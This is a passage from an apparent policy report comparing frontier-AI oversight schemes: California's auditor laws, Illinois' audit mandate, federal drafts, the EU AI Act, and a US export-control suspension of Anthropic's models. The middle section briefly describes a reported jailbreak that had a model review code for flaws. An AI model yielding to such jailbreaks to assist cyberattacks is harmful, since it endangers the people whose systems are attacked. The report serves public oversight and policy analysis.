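The committee also objected that the attorney general could not change a private regulator's plan and that the regulator would audit its own independence from the industry. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise to qualify, and that Fathom was one of them.

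Industry groups opposed the bill too, even though it offered their members immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce thought that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose private regulators and that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. TechNet, a trade association, preferred established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Both complained that the bill shut industry out of the new organizations. Their opposition suggests that immunity alone will not win industry's support, though frontier developers might still have accepted the offer, since these groups represent many kinds of companies.

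McNerney agreed to weaken the shield to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. But a committee held the bill back on May 23, 2025, according to the legislative tracker Plural (2025).

### From private regulators to qualified auditors

The bill returned in January 2026 without any protection from lawsuits. A new state commission would now designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The legislature changed the design twice more before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9.

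| Version | Who approves the private bodies? | Who writes the safety standard? | What is a certificate or audit worth in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | The private regulator | A complete defense, except for intentional harm |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | The private regulator | A presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | State commission | The IVO, in a plan the commission cannot change | Nothing specified |
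| June 2026 | State agency, using a commission's criteria | The commission, at a minimum and an advanced level | Nothing specified at first |
| September 2026 (law) | Government Operations Agency | No one is required to | Relevant, but not conclusive |

In the June version, a public commission would have written the standards that private auditors applied. That version came closest to what Hadfield and Clark want from government, but the final law has no commission. The Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about AI in health care, finance, transportation and every other field. It also worried that the commission's standards could become rules in practice without going through the public process that California requires for regulations.

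The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to develop three things:

1. Application requirements. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use.
2. Criteria for designation. These must cover whether the applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical skill, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses.
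3. Procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest, a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

An IVO may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but its fee cannot depend on what it finds. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no deadline for the agency to designate anyone.

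It also states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) gives a different impression by referring to "California's new audit requirements".

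### What California lost and gained

The main benefit is that injured people keep their right to sue. A developer can tell a court that it passed an audit under a standard the agency has identified, and the injured person can reply that the audit was too narrow or the standard too weak. This adds little to existing law because, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025, courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards.

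The law is also less vulnerable to constitutional challenge than a compulsory scheme would be, because an IVO has no power over anyone who does not hire it.

But developers lost most of their reason to take part. Ball's design relied on giving developers legal protection in exchange for scrutiny, but California instead offers a designation that they may or may not find useful in marketing, insurance or court. The six companies that signed the White House Accord might have used the designation to choose a credible auditor, but they promised to hire their auditors a year before California's criteria are due.

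Less obviously, the final law also reduces what the state will decide and know. The January version required each IVO to define an acceptable level of risk and propose measurements that would show whether a model stayed within it. Under the final law, applicants have to submit only their methods, and nobody has to define how much risk is acceptable.

The January version also required IVOs to report each year on the combined results of their assessments, the fixes they had ordered, and whether developers had made them. Under the final law, an IVO's annual report covers its own methods, governance and funding, so legislators will learn very little from it about the AI.

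A late change narrowed the audits as well. An earlier draft described an audit as a check of whether an AI system met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements of state law. The final text describes it as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply. A company can have good controls on paper and still make a dangerous product, as the certifier of PIP's breast implants discovered. IVOs must still show that they can assess a model's own risks, so they could offer more than the legal definition of an audit requires.

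### A register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of AI controls required by California law without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Unlike SB 813, this law imposes obligations on auditors, but it still does not require developers to hire one. It would probably not cover tests for dangerous abilities that METR runs at a company's request, with no state requirement involved.

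*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars a registered auditor from having a financial or business relationship with the company it audits that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and from auditing systems it helped to build. The auditor also cannot assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Its report must list anything within its scope that it did not assess and any important gaps in the access it received. This requirement responds to one of the worst problems with today's audits, which is that readers often cannot tell what the auditor never saw. However, the auditor has to give the report only to the company, which does not have to publish it.

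The legislature weakened one safeguard. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the developer right after finishing a favorable report. The KPMG scandal shows that the prospect of a job with a company can compromise the people who are supposed to be checking it.

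Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The agency can investigate other auditors, remove them from the register after giving them a chance to respond, and refer their cases to the attorney general.

The agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The agency may charge registration fees to cover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors registered and split a cost of $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small research group. The agency could charge less, but the state budget would have to cover the difference.

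### Why California started with the auditors

California legislators had tried several times to require AI audits, but the state had not enacted any such requirement by July 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists bills on frontier models, chatbots and health care that lost their audit requirements as they moved through the legislature. One was SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. An earlier version would have made them hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general.

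In a letter opposing AB 1405, business groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said the field had no common procedures or rules for professional conduct. The committee inferred that the main obstacle was the lack of an accepted way to decide who could audit and by what standard. If so, SB 813 and AB 1405 could remove an excuse for rejecting compulsory audits later.

The committee may have given the opponents too much credit. Business groups that say they would accept audits by qualified professionals also opposed the bill to register those professionals. Auditors also have little reason to invest in skills and methods until someone has to buy their services.

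### Illinois requires the audits first

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the third state with a law on frontier developers and the first to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act rely on developers to describe their own risks and safeguards. Under SB 53, large developers must say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they may answer that none were.

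The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that reached the same abilities with less computing power would escape it. From January 1, 2028, the process works as follows:

1. The developer hires an outside auditor once a year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
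2. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents. The developer can make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and forbid copies.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any important deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

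This oversight is binding but limited, because the developer still writes the framework it has to follow. If the developer promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check that it ran the test, but the law does not clearly require the auditor to judge whether the test was hard enough. An ambitious auditor might go further, because the same section of the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor can hardly judge whether a statement is misleading without examining the risk itself.

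The state has less access than the auditor. Officials can ask to see the audit report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security details. These redactions could hide a serious problem that the company and its auditor know about. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, which gives officials a basis for asking questions.

Under Illinois' law, nobody can stop a model's release because of a bad audit. From 2027, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles Hadfield's idea of a national registry, but the statement mainly identifies the company and its owners. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to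 Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law. They may welcome scrutiny, or they may expect to pass audits that check them against frameworks they write themselves. The audits will also cost money for rivals that are less careful, and a responsible developer would have good reason to want that.

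### Who will do the Illinois audits?

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, point out that no license, register or disciplinary board backs this phrase, and conclude that the law describes a profession that does not exist. They run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from such a profession.

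They argue that accounting firms know how to check compliance but have yet to build knowledge of frontier models into their methods. Specialist evaluators have that knowledge but usually test models instead of companies. They also argue that the law forbids the research ties many of these evaluators have with developers. This seems too strong, because the law forbids a financial interest, which a research partnership need not involve. METR, for example, takes no money from frontier developers, though a court might have to decide whether free access to their models counts as a financial interest.

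The developer also chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year, which is more worrying. The Illinois law has none of the features that made pollution audits more honest in Gujarat: random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund and rechecks by a second team. A legislature could add the first two without hiring AI experts. California's criteria may help in the meantime, since a developer in Illinois could choose an IVO to show that its auditor is competent, but the criteria aren't due until the day the Illinois audits begin.

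Companies that operate nationwide face a growing number of similar schemes. TechNet told the California Assembly committee that an Ohio bill, HB 628, and a pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5 reflect different assumptions about verification, and that developers could end up with conflicting definitions of best practice. Illinois has partly anticipated this problem by letting developers follow a federal law instead of its own, provided that the federal law's requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are at least roughly as strict.

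### Federal proposals

The federal legislation that comes closest to meeting that condition is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and discipline violators. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff.

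The draft improves on Illinois in two respects. An IVO would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the company followed them. The Center would receive the results and could refer problems to the US attorney general or another federal agency. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a public body supervises private auditors. The committee's summary does not mention any power for an IVO or the Center to stop a release.

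Anthropic called for government to have that power the same month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and wrote that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The company had been much more tentative in 2024, when it said nobody yet knew what standards such tests should use.

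Under a policy framework that Anthropic published with the essay, the outside evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question the company. They would then publish their own review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions and any redactions they considered unjustified. Anthropic also suggested that government fund evaluators, or arrange a shared pool of money, so that none would depend on a single developer. Of all these proposals, this one most directly addresses the problem of companies paying their own auditors.

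### The European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act gives private bodies and public officials responsibility for different areas. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover uses such as hiring, biometric identification and safety parts in regulated products. A company must show that such a system meets the requirements before selling it. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the company checks its own system. Some biometric systems need approval from a notified body, particularly if the company has not fully applied harmonised standards. Notified bodies are government-approved private certifiers, which also assess medical devices. AI inside a product that already needs outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's usual process.

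A company cannot legally sell a system that needs a certificate until a notified body issues one, and the notified body can later suspend or withdraw it. National authorities designate and monitor these bodies, and the PIP scandal shows how important that monitoring is.

Frontier models fall under a different part of the Act, on general-purpose AI, where no private body certifies anything. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to:

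- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so;
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

When outside experts evaluate a model, they work for the Commission, not the developer. The Commission can then use private expertise without letting the developer choose who evaluates its model. The Commission is also responsible for ordering these evaluations, so it needs to know when one is worth ordering and what to do with the results.

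Private evaluators have a second role under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories generally agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, but Meta must still comply with the Act.

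The table compares the enacted laws with the two federal proposals.

| Law or proposal | Is outside review compulsory? | Who writes the safety standard? | Who licenses the verifier? | Who can stop a release? | What legal benefit follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | The developer | Nobody | Nobody, on the basis of a safety review | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Nobody has to; IVOs propose their own methods | The state designates IVOs and registers auditors | Nobody | An audit is relevant in court, but not conclusive |
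| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer, within topics set by law | Nobody | Nobody, on the basis of an audit | None beyond complying with the law |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | The developer, but the IVO judges whether its framework is adequate | A federal center | No such power in the California committee's summary | None in that summary |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposals | Yes | Government would set the bar for release; developers would write risk reports for evaluators to review | Government would explore licensing | Government | None described |
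| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for some systems | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | National authorities | The notified body, where its certificate is required, and public authorities | Following harmonised standards creates a presumption of compliance |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | When the Commission orders it; signatories of the code also agree to it, with exceptions | The Act sets duties and the code adds detail | Nobody; the Commission chooses its own experts | The Commission | Following the code helps to show compliance |

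## How much capacity do governments have to oversee frontier AI?

Different parts of the US government hold the power to stop a frontier AI release and the skill to judge one. In June 2026, the government made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models by sending it a single letter. The federal office that specializes in testing such models has a budget of about $11 million a year and cannot give a developer any orders.

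### The federal testing office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and recently received its third name, the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It also promotes the companies whose models it tests, since it is the industry's main contact in government and is responsible for guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

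Estimates of CAISI's budget differ, probably because they count different things. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026) puts it at $11.0 million. A letter from House members, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), puts the amount Congress set aside at $10 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, counts $15 million and considers that too little. The administration has asked Congress for $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027, although the request would cut NIST's laboratory programs overall by about 14 percent. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

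Even the larger request is small compared with what developers spend on talent. Mueller and Yoo reported that some people with new doctorates in AI earn $800,000 in industry. At that rate, $11 million would pay for 13 people and $28 million for 35, with little or nothing left for computers. CAISI can employ more people than that because federal salaries are much lower, but many of them could earn several times as much at the companies they test. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost over military use of Claude was worth up to 18 times CAISI's yearly budget.

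Testing also requires access to models. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to investigate the Hugging Face incident. If developers charged CAISI for access, its entire budget would cover the access for about 27 such investigations. Voluntary agreements may spare CAISI that expense, but CAISI then depends on developers' consent, as METR does.

Congress may soon require CAISI to supervise private verifiers in addition to doing its own testing, as the draft Great American AI Act proposes.

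CAISI's freedom to publish is also in doubt. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He argued that these findings also help private evaluators and developers understand the technology (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI did later publish an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after those reports, but tests of Chinese models do little to help Americans check what their own companies claim.

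CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Chris Fall became director in April and resigned in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while still running NIST (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*).

### Britain, the European Union and California

Britain's AI Security Institute also works by agreement with developers. Britain created it in 2023 without legal power to demand a model or block its release. A developer that trusts the institute may give it early access, but can also refuse. The institute tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model's launch, as did US officials and private testers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

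The European Commission's powers under the AI Act are much stronger, but whether its AI Office can use them well depends on its staff. Tran (2026) warns in *Who Can Change Course?* that regulators can have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them. The Commission can bring in outside experts, but its officials still have to defend the findings against a developer that knows its own model better than anyone.

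California's Government Operations Agency will judge the verifiers instead of the models. The agency mainly oversees the state's own administration, including purchasing, personnel and information technology. The working groups that SB 813 requires should help it write sensible criteria, but some of their engineers will work for companies that may later hire the verifiers. Competing companies might expose one another's self-serving suggestions, except where they all benefit from a lenient rule.

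The agency can learn from an application who works for a verifier, who pays it and what methods it plans to use, but finding out whether those methods work is harder. The agency could test applicants on models with planted flaws, but someone would have to build those models. At the high end, the agency's early estimate of the cost of registering auditors under the companion bill was close to CAISI's whole budget. That money would pay for running a register, which requires different skills from testing a model.

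### A voluntary review run by security agencies

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that gave security agencies the main role in reviewing new models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies would develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer do three things:

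1. Ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The order does not mention CAISI, and NIST's director has only a consulting role. The legal publication Lawfare points out that this moved the review away from the civilian office that had been evaluating frontier models. There is a good case for using the NSA, which has far more experience with cyberattacks. Budd's letter calls its expertise in that field "world-class". But the threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it were mediocre at hacking.

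Industry had already won changes to the order. The White House canceled a signing ceremony in May after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, and the final version shortened the period of government access from 90 days. Opponents feared that a voluntary review could turn into a license requirement, and the order explicitly states that it does not create one. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute.

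Developers that take part have few procedural protections. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for answering a developer, and that a developer can do little to challenge a decision that its model is covered.

### Anthropic's two models

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and more powerful Mythos 5 models. Anthropic turned off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the department's action as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

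According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), the government acted after Amazon gave it a report about a jailbreak. White House officials worried that China could gain access to Mythos. Amazon's warning is more credible because the company is an investor in Anthropic and had a financial reason to keep quiet. If RANE's account is correct, the government relied on a private company for the crucial information, even though its own officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic's account of the order mentions no finding by CAISI, which is part of the department that sent the letter.

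Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. A demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government did not publish a technical case that would let outsiders check either side's claims.

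The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce can confidentially inform a company that it needs a license to export a particular item. American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But it is unclear whether using a chatbot counts as a release, because the user gets answers without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

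Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign companies can collect huge numbers of a model's answers and use them to train a rival, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned about this. But the export rules exclude some software that a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer to recover the original code, so the possibility of extraction alone may not be enough. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but it restricted foreigners from every country.

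The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, but the government started easing the restrictions three days later. It first let Anthropic provide Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable on July 1, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The order had already kept the models from the public for more than two weeks, which a later court ruling could not have undone.

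The order also showed that other governments could lose the access they need to test American models. It banned foreign users, and Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied testers, such as the British institute that had examined Fable a few weeks earlier. An American export control could similarly prevent European officials from testing an American model, even though European law entitles them to do so.

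### OpenAI's limited release

The White House's science policy office and its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, and OpenAI restricted the model without receiving a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The science office's total budget for 2026 was $8.0 million, according to the House Science Committee (2026), so its influence over OpenAI did not come from its own testing laboratory.

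Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave around 20 companies access to GPT-5.6 on June 26. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said publicly that this process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a wider release on July 8.

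The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat. OpenAI was already discussing its plans with officials, so it may also have shared the government's concerns, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight. Both companies signed the White House Accord three months later. The accord has no penalties, but the companies already knew that the government could act against them without any.

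The table compares how public bodies learn about models with what they can do about them.

| Public body | How it learns about a model | What it can do about a danger |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests under voluntary agreements | Advise, and publish if the administration allows it |
| NSA | Classified tests, with access that developers volunteer | Designate a model as covered, but not block it under the June order |
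| Commerce Department's export control office | In June, reportedly from a company's report | Require an export license, on an uncertain legal basis |
| White House offices | Discussions with developers | Ask for a restricted release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests by agreement with developers | Advise |
| European Commission's AI Office | Documents and evaluations that it can demand | Restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its developer |
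| California Government Operations Agency | Mainly verifiers' applications and annual reports | Suspend or remove a verifier, but not stop a model |

### A secret framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Only a small group knows which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for the British institute, which relies on developers being free to give it access to their models.

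Writing in August for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Conner argued that the government's steps together worked as a licensing system, though no single step created one. By this account, the government decided what standards a model must meet, who could use it early, and when the public could have it, all without authorization from Congress.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In September it agreed to narrow its request to a few kinds of records. On October 30 the government listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, but still refused to release any of them, claiming that every page was exempt from disclosure (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

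The list itself is informative:

- The framework is seven pages long and bears the date July 31.
- The only record that the government cites on its legal authority is a draft of the executive order from May 24, nine days before Trump signed the final version.
- The other 28 records are messages that tell AI companies which partners may use a covered model before its release. They run from June 25 to September 17, so the government was still approving early users two months after GPT-5.6's wide release.

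The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the names of the partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. Both are plausible reasons to withhold some pages, but they are less convincing as reasons to hide every rule that a developer is expected to follow. Tech Policy Press suggests publishing the level of computing power or ability that triggers a review while keeping the tests classified. Export controls on chips already work this way, with public limits on measures such as processor speed.

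### Decisive or arbitrary?

The events of June are strong evidence that a state can stop a release when it wants to. No evaluator, certifier or insurer could have done what the Commerce Department did with one letter. The government was also fast, which weakens the argument that public oversight is too slow for AI. But it was fast because it skipped public consultation, published criteria and advance notice, which are much of what makes agencies slow.

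Both supporters of private governance and many people who want more regulation fear this kind of power. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the supposedly voluntary order had set up a compulsory approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of licensing and suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic for their dispute over military use. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a company that competes with one his family had invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

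The administration's actions suggest that it had a real concern about hacking and was not only retaliating against Anthropic. It soon asked OpenAI for similar restraint, even though OpenAI had signed the kind of Pentagon deal that Anthropic refused. But its request to OpenAI came before a launch, whereas Anthropic got an order after launching. The difference could reflect the models, the timing or the companies' relations with the White House. Without published criteria or evidence, outsiders cannot tell which, and even if the government was right, it cannot easily show that.

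More private governance would not have prevented any of this, because the Commerce Department could still have sent the same letter if a licensed private regulator had certified Fable 5. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states keep formidable powers of coercion while frontier developers increasingly control the technical decisions and expertise that effective governance requires. A private regulator might supply some of that expertise, but only Congress and the courts can limit the government's coercive powers.

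Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to give the government power to restrict AI models. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Under either plan, officials would have to produce technical evidence that a judge could examine and a developer could answer. The NSA could keep its best evidence secret, so much of this work would probably fall to CAISI, whose tests are unclassified. CAISI would need more staff and permission to publish its findings.

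## Does private governance crowd out public expertise and public rules?

A private scheme can affect what government does as well as what developers do. Critics fear that it could weaken public rules or public expertise, an effect called crowding out. The term covers three separate claims.

| Claim | How it would happen | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schemes reduce the demand for law | Voters and officials hear that companies are dealing with a problem and stop asking for legislation | Support for a law falls when people learn about a voluntary scheme | Support holds up or rises, and laws follow |
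| Private schemes drain or idle public expertise | Skilled officials leave for private bodies, or stay but stop doing the work themselves | An agency's skills decline after it hands over work, and similar agencies that kept the work do better | The agency lacked the skills beforehand, or gains them while the private scheme grows |
| Private schemes shape later rules in industry's favor | Legislators copy standards that companies wrote for themselves | New laws ask for little that companies were not already doing | New laws impose duties that companies had avoided |

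None of these claims implies the others. Voters could keep demanding a law while the agency that would enforce it loses its best engineers. A legislature could also act quickly but copy the industry's own rules.

### Do voluntary schemes reduce the demand for law?

The most direct evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules, to see how each responded when companies volunteered to restrain themselves. Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

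Malhotra explains in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that companies act first to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem and that costly regulation is unnecessary. Earlier research focused on lobbying, in which a company argues against a rule. A voluntary program can prevent a rule without any argument, because the people who wanted the rule lose interest in it.

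*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) found a similar effect in Switzerland. It reports a survey experiment with 1,564 people on how to regulate Swiss companies' conduct abroad, which was the subject of a referendum at the time. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

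Corporate action can also increase public support for a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of how support for a legal requirement changes after companies voluntarily adopt the same practice, as some have with cage-free eggs. Announcing the change sometimes raised support for the law, though the effect depended on people's politics. One possible reason is that the announcement persuades people the problem is serious enough to need a rule.

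These results may be compatible, because the experiments asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues paired a modest program with a much stricter rule, whereas cases like the cage-free one involve a law that requires what companies are already doing. If the same pattern holds for AI, which nobody has tested, developers that hire outside auditors could make voters more willing to require audits of all developers but less supportive of giving government the power to stop a release.

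Most of the leading American developers signed the White House Accord, and broad participation is one of the features that made voluntary programs effective at reducing demand for public rules. But the accord has no penalties, so people may not find it credible enough to change their minds about needing those rules.

American opinion polls show no collapse in demand for AI rules. In August 2023, weeks after leading companies made their first safety commitments to the White House, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 56 percent of voters wanted a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 percent did not. In 2026, voters preferred mandatory review of AI to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. Respondents to those questions had to choose between two positions,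 which can make opinions look firmer than they are.

People are also suspicious of the industry's proposals. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a poll from June 2026, 43 percent thought the rules AI companies had suggested for themselves were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. This distrust should make it harder for a voluntary scheme to satisfy voters. But the poll cannot show how much stronger the demand for law would have been if the companies had promised nothing.

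### Did AI companies' promises delay binding rules?

In 2023, the White House secured its first voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, covering product safety, system security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 indicators that outsiders can score. It also points out that starting with voluntary commitments lets companies try different methods before lawmakers require one.

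Such promises can turn out differently, as the history of watermarking shows. Watermarking adds a hidden signal to AI-generated content so that people can identify it. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) recounts that the companies' commitments explicitly mentioned watermarking. President Biden's executive order on AI then encouraged allied countries to support similar voluntary commitments. In Europe, the AI Act instead made transparency about AI-generated content a legal duty, which a voluntary code helps companies carry out.

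The American approach depended on who was president. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that President Trump revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements in January 2025. That change followed an election, and it would be hard to blame it on the companies' promises.

After the voluntary White House commitments, two states passed binding laws: California enacted SB 53 in 2025, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement in 2026. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before the commitments, and later enacted it. The commitments therefore did not prevent binding rules, but the order of events doesn't show whether those rules would have come sooner without the commitments.

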